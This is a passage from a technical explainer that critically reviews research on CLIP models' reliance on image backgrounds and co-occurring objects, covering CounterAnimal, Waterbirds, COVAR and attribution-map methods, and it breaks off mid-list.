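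Wang and colleagues then used a CLIP model to select which photographs to keep. The model was a ViT-B/32, a small Vision Transformer, trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million web image-text pairs. It classified the photographs using the prompt "A photo of {label}." with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates. Wang and colleagues kept a class if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. This left 45 classes with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

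The two groups are based on the model's accuracy, not on how common each background is. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, nevertheless calls them "common" and "counter", and some later papers use similar names. To check whether the easy backgrounds were also the more common ones, Wang and colleagues compared the groups with their counts of backgrounds in LAION-5B for 44 classes. The easy background was more common in 36 classes, less common in seven and tied in one, but many of the counts are small.

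### Polar bears, vultures and water snakes

The checkpoint used to select the photographs recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Other checkpoints' accuracy fell less on the same photographs.

| CLIP checkpoint | Polar bear, snow | Polar bear, grass | Vulture, sky | Vulture, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
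| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected the photographs) | 97.6% | 70.9% | 87.8% | 41.8% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 96.0% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI data | 100% | 93.6% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 99.2% | 79.1% | 76.2% | 67.3% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 100% | 90.9% | 98.0% | 82.7% |

OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost only 6.4 points of accuracy on polar bears (the paper prints 16.36, which does not match the accuracies it reports). The percentages imply about 110 photographs of polar bears on grass and 98 of vultures in trees, so the accuracy of the checkpoint used for selection has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points on each of these hard groups.

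The vulture result is harder to interpret than the polar bear result. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched with its wings folded, so the two groups differ in posture as well as background. Wang and colleagues also found sky behind only one of the 100 LAION-5B images they checked for vultures, and they did not count those with trees. Their count is therefore no evidence that vultures are associated with the sky in web data.

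The checkpoint used for selection had its largest drop in accuracy on water snakes, from 68.9% in water to 1.2% on the ground. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 72.9% to 8.6% on the same class. The prompt contains the word "water", which may bring it closer to images of water even if the training data rarely showed these snakes in water.

### Drops by model

The next table gives average accuracy over the 45 classes. In the encoder names, B, L and H stand for increasing model sizes, and the number after the slash is the width of an image patch in pixels.

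| Encoder | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M (selected the photographs) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, OpenAI data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
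| ViT-H/14, 384-pixel images | CLIP, DFN-5B | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

All 28 CLIP checkpoints in the main comparison were less accurate on the hard photographs, by 6.6 to 30.2 points. These figures give each class equal weight. If each photograph has equal weight, the drop is larger for every model, and for the DFN-5B model in the table it rises from 6.6 to 11.3 points.

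In most of the mistakes, at least by the larger models, the right name is still among the top five. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranked the right name first for 70.3% of the hard photographs and in its top five for 93.2%. Its top-five accuracy was only 2.9 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. A change of background therefore often changes which of several closely ranked classes comes first, without making the animal unrecognisable. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that accuracy alone cannot separate reliance on backgrounds from confusion between similar classes.

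### Whether ImageNet-trained models are more robust

OpenAI's CLIP lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the ImageNet-trained model with the same ViT-B/16 encoder lost 10.0. Wang and colleagues conclude from comparisons like this one that ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal.

Some of the difference reflects general accuracy, because the ImageNet models trained on labelled examples of the 1,000 classes in the test, while CLIP had only the class names. Among models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs, the ImageNet advantage is smaller and less consistent. A ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B scored 80.4% on the easy photographs and 64.2% on the hard ones, almost the same as the ImageNet ViT-B/32. But OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored nearly 5 points lower on the hard photographs than the ImageNet ViT-B/16, though their easy scores were about equal.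 The CLIP model trained on DFN-5B had the smallest drop of any model in either family.

The selection of the photographs is a bigger problem for the comparison. Suppose two models rely on backgrounds equally. Each loses 20 points on half the animal classes and nothing on the other half, and the two models' weak classes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the classes where the first model drops, the first model loses 20 points on the resulting test and the second loses 10 on average. Selecting with the second model would reverse the result.

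Chance also inflates the drop. If a class has five backgrounds with 130 photographs each, and the model's true accuracy is 60% on all of them, the best and worst measured accuracies will still differ by about 10 points on average, twice the threshold for keeping a class. Some of this difference carries over to other models because some photographs are hard for all of them.

Wang and colleagues reply that the photographs for a test of CLIP's shortcuts have to be selected with a CLIP model. They point out that the drop also appears in checkpoints with other encoders and training data. They also repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to select the photographs, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table compares the drops, in percentage points, of models with the same type of encoder.

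| Encoder | OpenAI CLIP, CounterAnimal | ImageNet model, CounterAnimal | OpenAI CLIP, CounterAnimal-I | ImageNet model, CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

The ranking reverses in all four rows. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method works for any kind of model and that models learn different shortcuts from web data and from ImageNet. CounterAnimal therefore cannot establish which kind of training is more robust in general. It can show that ImageNet models are less affected by backgrounds that confuse one CLIP checkpoint, and CounterAnimal-I shows roughly the converse. A fairer comparison would use backgrounds chosen without regard to either kind of model's accuracy.

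Wang and colleagues list the easy and hard backgrounds for nine animal classes in both versions of the test. The two models used to select the backgrounds produced the same easy background for eight of the classes, but different hard backgrounds for seven.

The selection also overfitted to details of the original set-up. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompts instead of using one, the selecting checkpoint's drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points, while that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 23.5 to 20.1. They conclude that the selection overfitted mainly to the prompt rather than the checkpoint. But the selecting checkpoint still had the largest drop of all 28, so the choice of checkpoint probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have overfitted heavily to that checkpoint for a few classes. For example, the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M was 9 points more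 accurate at recognising beavers on the hard background than on the easy one.

### Model size and training data

Wang and colleagues left ViT-B/32 models and LAION-400M out of their comparisons of model size and training data, because the checkpoint used for selection was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Larger models had smaller drops in accuracy. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14, 12.6 for ViT-H/14 and 10.6 for the largest, ViT-bigG/14. Among OpenAI's ResNets, it was 23.3 points for the ResNet-50 and 13.5 for the largest.

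Training on more data did not reliably reduce the drop. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as OpenAI's dataset, yet the models trained on it had larger drops (20.0 points against 16.5 for ViT-B/16, and 16.0 against 15.1 for ViT-L/14). Stricter filtering was associated with smaller drops. The ViT-L/14 models trained on DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, two heavily filtered datasets, lost 9.4 and 10.2 points. Within DataComp, a ViT-B/16 trained on a subset of 140 million pairs lost 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the full set. The second model also trained for about ten times as long, so the improvement may not come from the extra data.

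The drop in accuracy can shrink without a model giving the background less weight, because there are fewer points to lose as accuracy approaches 100%. OpenAI's ResNet-50 misclassified 36.0% of the easy photographs and 59.3% of the hard ones, about 1.6 times as many. The DFN-5B model with the smallest drop misclassified 9.8% and 16.3%, about 1.7 times as many. Across all 28 CLIP checkpoints, this ratio is between 1.5 and 2.1 and does not fall as models grow. For the ImageNet models, it is between 1.5 and 1.8. Larger models and better-filtered data therefore reduced errors on both kinds of photograph by roughly similar proportions.

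At the other extreme, a checkpoint trained on only 1.4 million image-text pairs was right on 0.02% of the easy photographs and 0.01% of the hard ones. Its accuracy dropped very little on the hard photographs because it was already close to zero on the easy ones.

Low accuracy also makes it harder to interpret the results for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two models that connect an image encoder to a language model. Wang and colleagues asked them to name the main object in each photograph and compared how well each of 20 easily confused names fitted as the answer. The paper's main table mistakenly lists their results beside CLIP's from the 1,000-class test, but an appendix gives CLIP's 20-class results. MiniGPT-4 fell from 48.0% to 39.7% and LLaVA-1.5 from 40.1% to 30.1%, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1%. LLaVA-1.5 lost fewer points than CLIP but a larger share of its accuracy,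 a quarter compared with a sixth. These results do not show that adding a language model makes an image encoder more robust to backgrounds.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

A drop may also come from other differences between the easy and hard photographs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by cropping each CounterAnimal photograph to the animal and replacing the background with grey. The gap hardly changed for two strong models, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B.

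If the background had caused those gaps, removing it should have closed them, so most of the gap in these two models must come from the animals' appearance or some other difference between the photographs. This finding does not extend to every checkpoint, and the models with the largest drops may well rely more on the background. Even so, a CounterAnimal drop is not a direct measure of background reliance.

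### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset avoids some of these problems because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. A bird's posture and the light on it therefore do not depend on the scene behind it. However, the pictures are artificial, and a model may also react to their cut edges and mismatched lighting.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training set has 3,498 land birds on land but only 184 on water, and 1,057 water birds on water but only 56 on land. A model trained on these pictures can easily learn to rely on the background. A zero-shot CLIP model is not trained on them, so if it relies on the background, it must have learned to do so in pretraining.

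In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land, a drop of 18.2 points. For land birds the drop was 8.6 points. Yang and colleagues found larger drops in two versions of OpenAI's CLIP.

| OpenAI model and test | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on land | Land bird on water |
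|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Ranasinghe and colleagues | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues | 91.6% | 59.0% | 93.4% | 44.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images, Yang and colleagues | 55.6% | 34.0% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

The two measures of robustness rank the last two models differently. The ViT-L/14 has the lower worst-group accuracy, 34.0% compared with 44.9%, but the ResNet-50 depends more on the background. The ResNet-50's accuracy drops by 33 points for water birds and 49 for land birds, while the ViT-L/14's drops by 22 and 9. The ViT-L/14 classifies too many birds as land birds on either background, and different prompts might correct much of that without changing the image encoder.

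The class name may contribute to the drop here, as it may for water snakes. A prompt containing "waterbird" may match a picture of a lake partly because of the word "water". Waterbirds therefore tests both the image encoder and the wording of the labels, and a test with species names might give a different result.

Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained their own version of standard CLIP, which recognised 80.2% of water birds on water and 48.1% on land. They built a variant, CLIPpy, whose image vector takes the maximum of each feature over all positions in the image, and started both of its encoders from pretrained weights. CLIPpy scored 76.9% on water and 74.9% on land, so the drop shrank from 32 points to 2. CLIPpy still used a contrastive loss, so this loss does not inevitably produce a large dependence on backgrounds. Because the starting weights and the method of combining features both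 changed, the result does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Objects that appear together

Yang and colleagues searched ImageNet for accompanying objects whose presence affected the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50. An automatic detector listed the other objects in each picture. For each class and object, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy on pictures without the object from its accuracy on pictures with it. They ranked the differences and inspected the largest by hand, because some objects or features are a legitimate part of a class. They used ImageNet's training pictures because its validation set has only 50 pictures per class.

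| Class | Accuracy gap (points) | Accompanying object | Class it is confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| baby pacifier | 62.1 | baby | water bottle |
| can opener | 45.2 | can | letter opener |
| eraser | 18.5 | hand | pencil case |
| whistle | 15.2 | ring | padlock |
| pencil sharpener | 8.4 | pencil | pencil case |

The paper's text gives a gap of about 69 points for the pacifier, including 69.2 on the small validation set, so the exact size is uncertain, but CLIP recognised pacifiers far less often when no baby was in the picture.

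In three of the five cases, the class name contains the name of the accompanying object. A prompt for "baby pacifier" also mentions a baby, so a picture of a baby may match it even if the model has learned little about pacifiers. The eraser and the whistle don't have this problem, and their gaps are much smaller than the two largest. Yang and colleagues chose these examples because their gaps were prominent, so the table doesn't show what is typical of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Pictures with and without the accompanying object may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the pacifier in the frame.

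ImageNet-trained models have similar weaknesses. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a ResNet-50 recognised 55% of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, but only 24% of those without a collar. Models trained on the CelebA dataset often misclassify the hair colour of its blond men, but Yang and colleagues found that CLIP did not lose accuracy on them. A correlation in a test dataset affects a zero-shot model only if the model learned the same correlation from other data.

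*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) compares the effects of backgrounds and accompanying objects on UrbanCars, a two-class set of composite pictures of urban and country cars. Three CLIP encoders scored 80–84% when both the background and the accompanying object matched the type of car. Accuracy fell to 68–75% when only the object conflicted, and to 33–36% when only the background did. Guessing would score about 50%, so in this test the background often outweighed the car. However, "urban" and "country" also describe settings, so prompts containing these words may lead the model to match the background.

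### Later work with the same datasets

The main results on CounterAnimal, Waterbirds and ImageNet date from 2022 to 2024. In 2025, *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* again found that several unmodified CLIP models with different encoders lost much of their accuracy on Waterbirds when the bird and background conflicted. None of the 28 CLIP checkpoints that Wang and colleagues tested used SigLIP's loss.

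More recent papers use CounterAnimal for other purposes. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns it into two-class tasks, such as telling ptarmigan from prairie chicken. In training, each bird appears on only one background, and most of the test pictures reverse the pairing. *SwordBench* (2026) uses the easy photographs for training and validation in experiments on steering image representations. Both measure what happens after further training or intervention, so their results cannot be compared with the zero-shot drops above. Readers can test a newer checkpoint on the public CounterAnimal photographs, preferably with several prompts and a second test on the same animals against a grey background.

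## Tests on edited images and maps of where the model looks

CounterAnimal compares photographs of the same species in different places, but those photographs also differ in other ways, which limits what it can show about backgrounds. Researchers have also tried to isolate the background by editing a picture to change the background while keeping the object, or by computing an *attribution map*, which estimates how much each image region contributed to a prediction. *Concept Regions Matter*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, uses both methods and argues that backgrounds cause far fewer of CLIP's errors than the CounterAnimal results suggest. However, the accuracy it reports on its own edited pictures suggests that backgrounds matter more than its maps indicate.

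### How Cluster-based Concept Importance works

A Vision Transformer keeps one vector for each image patch and an extra vector, the class token, which becomes the vector for the whole image. The class token gathers information from the patches through attention, which gives each patch a weight. Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) measures how much an image's similarity to a prompt falls when the model cannot read from one part of the image. It needs no extra training and has four steps.

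1. Sort the patches into $K$ clusters, so that patches with similar vectors fall together. One cluster may cover an animal's body and another the grass. The researchers use $K=7$ and found little difference between 3 and 10.
2. Block one cluster $k$ by setting the attention scores of its patches to minus infinity, which reduces their weights to zero.
3. Recalculate the similarity between the image and the prompt. If it was $s$ before and is $s_k$ now, the drop is $\Delta s_k=s-s_k$.
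4. Repeat this for every cluster, and colour each one on the map according to its share of the total drop:

$$
w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Delta s_j}
$$

In the earlier example, the model mistook a polar bear on grass for a brown bear, with a similarity of 0.28 to the "brown bear" prompt. Suppose the picture has three clusters. Blocking the bear lowers the similarity to 0.22, blocking the grass lowers it to 0.25, and blocking distant trees lowers it to 0.27. The drops are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the map highlights the bear most strongly.

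Blocking a cluster can also raise the similarity, which makes its drop negative. The published formula does not account for this. For example, drops of 0.06, −0.05 and 0.01 add up to only 0.02 and give weights of 3, −2.5 and 0.5, which cannot be interpreted as shares.

Versions of *Concept Regions Matter* conflict on the second step. The 2025 preprint and a 2026 workshop version apply the block at every layer of the encoder. The CVPR supplement applies it only in the final layer, and gives this as the reason CCI does not need a full pass through the model for each cluster. A block at every layer prevents any information in the grass patches from reaching the class token. If the block is only in the final layer, the class token and the bear's patches already contain information about the grass, which the block does not remove. The map would then understate the effect of the grass and attribute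 part of it to the bear.

To check the maps, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with random noise, a few at a time, and tracked the model's accuracy on ImageNet. Of the methods they tried, CCI made accuracy fall fastest. The area under its accuracy curve was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the next best method, Grad-ECLIP. CCI therefore finds regions that matter to the model, but the test may overstate its advantage somewhat, because noise in one solid block can destroy an object sooner than the same amount of scattered noise. In a separate study, 41 participants preferred CCI's maps in 91% of comparisons, but people probably like maps that neatly cover the object whether or not the model relied on it.

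### The attribution-based critique of CounterAnimal

To classify errors, the researchers computed a CCI map for the wrong class the model chose. They compared the map with an outline of the foreground from GroundedSAM, a tool that finds objects named in a text prompt. GroundedSAM's outlines closely matched the reference outlines for a set of 12,419 ImageNet pictures. The researchers counted an error as background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike. If they do, as with a chimpanzee and a siamang (a black gibbon), the researchers counted the error as a fine-grained confusion.

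*Concept Regions Matter* applies this procedure to a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues divided into easy and hard groups according to a CLIP model's accuracy. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% of those on the hard ones. The researchers regard these shares as nearly identical and conclude that the accuracy gap is mostly due to causes other than the background. Fine-grained confusions made up about 60% of the errors. Poses also differ between the groups, for example in the flamingo photographs.

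The model makes more errors on the hard photographs, so a similar share of errors there represents a larger share of photographs. Background-driven errors affected 2.0% of all easy photographs (6.2% of the 32.1% that the model got wrong) and 3.4% of all hard ones, making them about 70% more common among the hard photographs. They still account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. If the maps are right, the critique therefore holds for this model even when these errors are measured as a share of all photographs. The experiment with grey backgrounds supports the same conclusion, since the gap hardly changed for two other models.

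The procedure also uses a narrow definition of background. The GroundedSAM prompt contains the class name and the words "foreground objects", so that other prominent objects count as foreground. When CLIP labelled a picture of a polar bear "bucket" because it also showed a bucket, the error counted as foreground-driven, although the bucket is part of the scene context. About a third of the errors on CounterAnimal and nearly half on ImageNet are neither background-driven nor fine-grained. Some involve distracting objects like the bucket, so the shares above understate how often the scene context as a whole misled the model.

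### COVAR

For a more controlled test, the same researchers built COVAR (Controlled Variants). They chose 33 ImageNet classes, including the zebra, slug, submarine, stove and pretzel, and took 50 pictures of each. The image-editing model Emu2 then placed each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track, a desert, a snowy landscape, a living room and a city at night. This produced 33,000 pictures, each of which also has 11 altered versions: four with a smaller object, two from other viewpoints, two mirrored (horizontally and vertically), and one each shifted, cropped and rotated. The full set has 396,000 pictures, made from only 1,650 source images.

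When OpenAI's ViT-B/16 chose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, its accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the pictures with new backgrounds than on the originals. Accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live by streams). The drop also differed between models. On barn spiders, accuracy fell by about 80% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and about 20% for the ViT-B/16.

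Some wrong answers clearly follow the background. CLIP's most frequent predictions for pictures with a railway track were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". COVAR has no bullet train or freight car class, so those two answers were always wrong. In one example, the model recognised an African elephant beside a railway track, but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller. In another, it labelled a barn spider on a beach as a crab.

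The 20 backgrounds include familiar settings for some of the objects, such as desert for the camel, swamp for the bullfrog and snow for the polar bear. The 23.8-point drop therefore averages over familiar and strange settings, unlike the easy-hard drops on CounterAnimal.

### When the background changes the answer but the map points at the animal

A background can cause an error without standing out on the map. For the polar bear on grass, the map was hottest on the bear, and the two species look alike, so the procedure would call the error a fine-grained confusion. But the model classified the same bear correctly on snow, so the background caused the error.

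CCI does not show this because it maps the image's similarity to one class, while the prediction depends on the difference between its similarities to two classes. A bear's shape adds a lot to the similarity with both "polar bear" and "brown bear", so it dominates both maps but doesn't determine which class the model predicts. A map of the difference between the two similarities would be more informative, but it still would not show an absent background, such as the snow that would have produced the right answer.

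COVAR suggests that such cases are common. The ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds, and 15.6% of those errors were background-driven, which is 7.5% of the pictures. Even if the model had classified all of those pictures correctly before the edit, they would account for less than a third of the 23.8-point drop. In the rest of the drop, the model's answer became wrong after the background changed, though the map still pointed at the foreground. Either the new background made the model switch between similar classes, or the editing damaged the object. The published results do not separate the two explanations.

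This argument weakens the conclusion about CounterAnimal, because background can have a large effect on accuracy even if only a small share of errors are background-driven. But it doesn't show that Wang and colleagues' interpretation is right, since their easy and hard photographs also differ in pose and distance. The direct way to test whether the background matters for a given photograph is to replace it and see whether the model's answer changes.

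### Results for 18 checkpoints

*Concept Regions Matter* gives background-driven and fine-grained errors as percentages for 18 checkpoints. These must be percentages of the errors, not of all pictures, because the most accurate model's two figures add up to 70% on the pictures with new backgrounds, although it got only 35% of those pictures wrong. For 13 of the checkpoints, the table shows the background-driven share multiplied by the error rate. This is the percentage of pictures with a background-driven error, which is easier to compare between models. SigLIP 2 is the successor to SigLIP, and images are 224 pixels wide unless the table gives another size.

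| Encoder | Training | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors, % of pictures | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven errors, % of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI data | 47.9% | 7.3 | 22.1% | 29.8 |
| ViT-B/32, 256 pixels | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 10.4 | 24.2% | 38.4 |
| ViT-B/32, 256 pixels | SigLIP 2 | 54.8% | 16.3 | 25.6% | 34.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI data | 52.2% | 7.5 | 25.0% | 25.4 |
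| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 6.3 | 27.2% | 22.2 |
| ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | SigLIP 2 | 64.1% | 7.1 | 37.8% | 22.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI data | 56.5% | 7.4 | 28.3% | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 6.8 | 30.1% | 24.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 5.9 | 32.6% | 20.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 6.5 | 31.0% | 23.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 6.8 | 33.5% | 21.7 |
| ViT-SO/14 | SigLIP 2 | 63.3% | 9.3 | 36.9% | 26.7 |
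| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 5.5 | 39.3% | 18.5 |

The researchers conclude that larger models still rely on backgrounds, because background-driven errors remain about 30% of all errors when the object is small. The converted figures, which give these errors as a share of pictures, suggest that size helps with small objects but makes little difference otherwise. Among models trained on LAION-2B, background-driven errors on small objects fall from 24.8% of pictures for the ViT-L/14 to 21.7% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. On objects of normal size, they stay between 6.5% and 6.8%. The ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B has one of the lowest rates of all 18 checkpoints on both kinds of picture.

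*Concept Regions Matter* also links curated training data, such as DataComp-1B, to lower background reliance. This is true of the ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16, though the differences on normal-sized objects are only about 1 to 1.5 points. The opposite is true of the ViT-B/32. The DataComp version makes background-driven errors on 10.4% of pictures, compared with 7.3% for OpenAI's, even though it is 8 points more accurate on new backgrounds. The two models use slightly different image sizes, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference in this direction. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a low rate of these errors. The SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 recognises far more of the objects than OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but makes more background-driven errors on both kinds of picture.

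Smaller patches reduce reliance on the background in some cases but not all. When trained on DataComp-1B, the ViT-B/32 makes background-driven errors on 10.4% of pictures, compared with 6.3% for the ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches. When trained on OpenAI's data, the two encoders perform about equally on normal-sized objects, and the smaller patches help only when the object is small.

A new viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as a smaller object did, and by more for 12 of the 18 checkpoints. The researchers find that it did not greatly increase reliance on the background, since the background-driven share of errors for DataComp's ViT-L/14 rose only from 15.7% to 17.1%. The model's rate of background-driven errors doubled to 11.9% of pictures, but its other errors increased at about the same pace.

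### Small objects and the overlap rule

Making the object smaller cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 25.0%. Background-driven errors rose by 18 points, about two thirds of that loss. The method probably does not work equally well for objects of all sizes. If it did, this result would be the clearest sign of background reliance in COVAR.

Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover. A ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, so the average cluster has 28. The researchers do not state how they turn the graded map into a region, so this example uses the hottest cluster. If a tiny object covers two patches and both lie in that cluster, the overlap with the object is 2/28, or 0.07, while the overlap with the background is 26/196, or 0.13. The procedure would then attribute an error to the background even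 if the model had used only the object.

For larger objects, the rule can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the object covers 40 patches and 8 of the 28 highlighted patches are on it. The overlap is 8/60, or 0.13, with the object and 20/164, or 0.12, with the background. The rule would count the error as foreground-driven although most of the highlighted region is background. It may therefore exaggerate the difference between small and normal-sized objects. A simpler measure, such as the share of the map's total weight that falls on the background, would avoid this problem but not the one with small objects, because a cluster larger than the object always includes some background.

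Cropping the pictures is a small check that depends less on the maps. It removes some background and enlarges the object without generating anything new. Cropping raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 54.8%, and 15 of the 18 checkpoints improved. Object size or surroundings therefore matter, but the gains from cropping are much smaller than the losses from shrinking.

### What editing can change besides the background

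The COVAR researchers instructed Emu2 to edit only the background, but that does not guarantee that the subject stayed unchanged. Participants in the human study gave the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object, which rules out gross damage but not small changes in texture. People may overlook such changes, but they could matter for telling one lizard from another, and the alligator lizard was one of the classes with the largest drops.

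The researchers could have added a control in which Emu2 redrew each object's original background. Any loss of accuracy on those pictures would measure the damage done by the editing itself, which they could then subtract from the 23.8 points. Accuracy on familiar combinations, such as the camel in the desert, would give a rougher estimate of that damage.

Part of the loss on the smaller objects is probably due to missing detail and not a shortcut. To make these pictures, the researchers extended the originals outwards by up to a factor of eight and used a second generative model, Stable Diffusion, to fill in the new area. A mask protected the object from being redrawn, but it ended up with far fewer pixels. A person might not recognise it either, and would reasonably guess from the surroundings. Every class lost at least 25% on these pictures, including the zebra, which lost only about 5%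 on average in the other sets.

### Captions that name an erased object

Retrieval tests remove an accompanying object and keep the background. In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) erased every object of one class from MS-COCO photographs and filled the gaps with an inpainting model, which paints in plausible surroundings. They then used CLIP to pick the best-matching captions from the dataset. After they erased a frisbee from a picture of dogs, CLIP returned "Two dogs sharing a frisbee in their mouth in the snow". After they erased the food from a picture of a dog, it returned a caption about a dog eating from a plate.

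Kim and colleagues count a caption as correct if it mentions what is still in the picture and does not mention what they erased. By this measure, the first caption was correct for 58.6% of the edited MS-COCO pictures with CLIP and 60.2% with BLIP, a related model. The captions that failed, roughly 40%, may name an erased object, leave out the objects that remain, or both.

A caption with one wrong noun can still be the best match available. The frisbee caption correctly mentions two dogs and snow, so it may score higher than a vaguer caption with no mistakes. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues searched captions from the training and validation sets as well as the test set. But the caption may still match because CLIP is insensitive to a single wrong word, rather than because it infers a frisbee from the dogs. Comparing two captions that differ only in the word "frisbee" would separate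 these explanations. Some inferences may also be sensible, since a dog with its jaws around an erased object still has the posture of a dog holding something.

CLIP made similar mistakes with unedited photographs, so editing artefacts do not fully explain the errors. For a photograph of a baseball player with no bat in view, it chose a caption about a man swinging a bat.

Further training changed this behaviour without changing ordinary retrieval. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of CLIP on MS-COCO and another on MS-COCO plus about 45,000 edited pictures. They had erased an object from each edited picture and removed any mention of it from the caption.

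| CLIP version | Correct first caption, edited pictures | Own caption ranked first, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 58.6% | 50.6% |
| trained on MS-COCO | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| trained on MS-COCO and edited pictures | 70.1% | 65.6% |

The last two models are equally good at ordinary retrieval but differ by 10 points on the edited pictures. The improvement may partly come from training on edited images. On a smaller dataset, Flickr30k, the edited pictures added only 1.2 points. Filling the gaps with plain black during training raised the MS-COCO score to 68.9%, almost as much as realistic inpainting did, so much of the gain may come from the corrected captions.

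### Components inside the model

Maps and edits both start from regions of the picture, so they miss errors that arise from the wording of a prompt. *From What to How* (also cited in the section on contrastive training) looks for errors in the model's internal vector instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites this vector as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Here, each image activates 64 of 30,000 components. Researchers can find out what a component responds to by looking at the images that activate it most.

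The researchers estimate how much a component contributes to the similarity with a prompt by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the similarity changes with that activation. The product approximates how far the similarity would fall if they set the component to zero. Activation alone doesn't reliably show what the model uses, because a strongly active component can contribute nothing or even lower the similarity.

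The search for errors compares two sets of images. The researchers first recorded how much each component normally contributes on true images of a class. They then took images of other things that scored nearly as high for that class, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its normal level. After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they had over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

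- ambiguous words, such as "crane";
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat";
- text that appears in the image;
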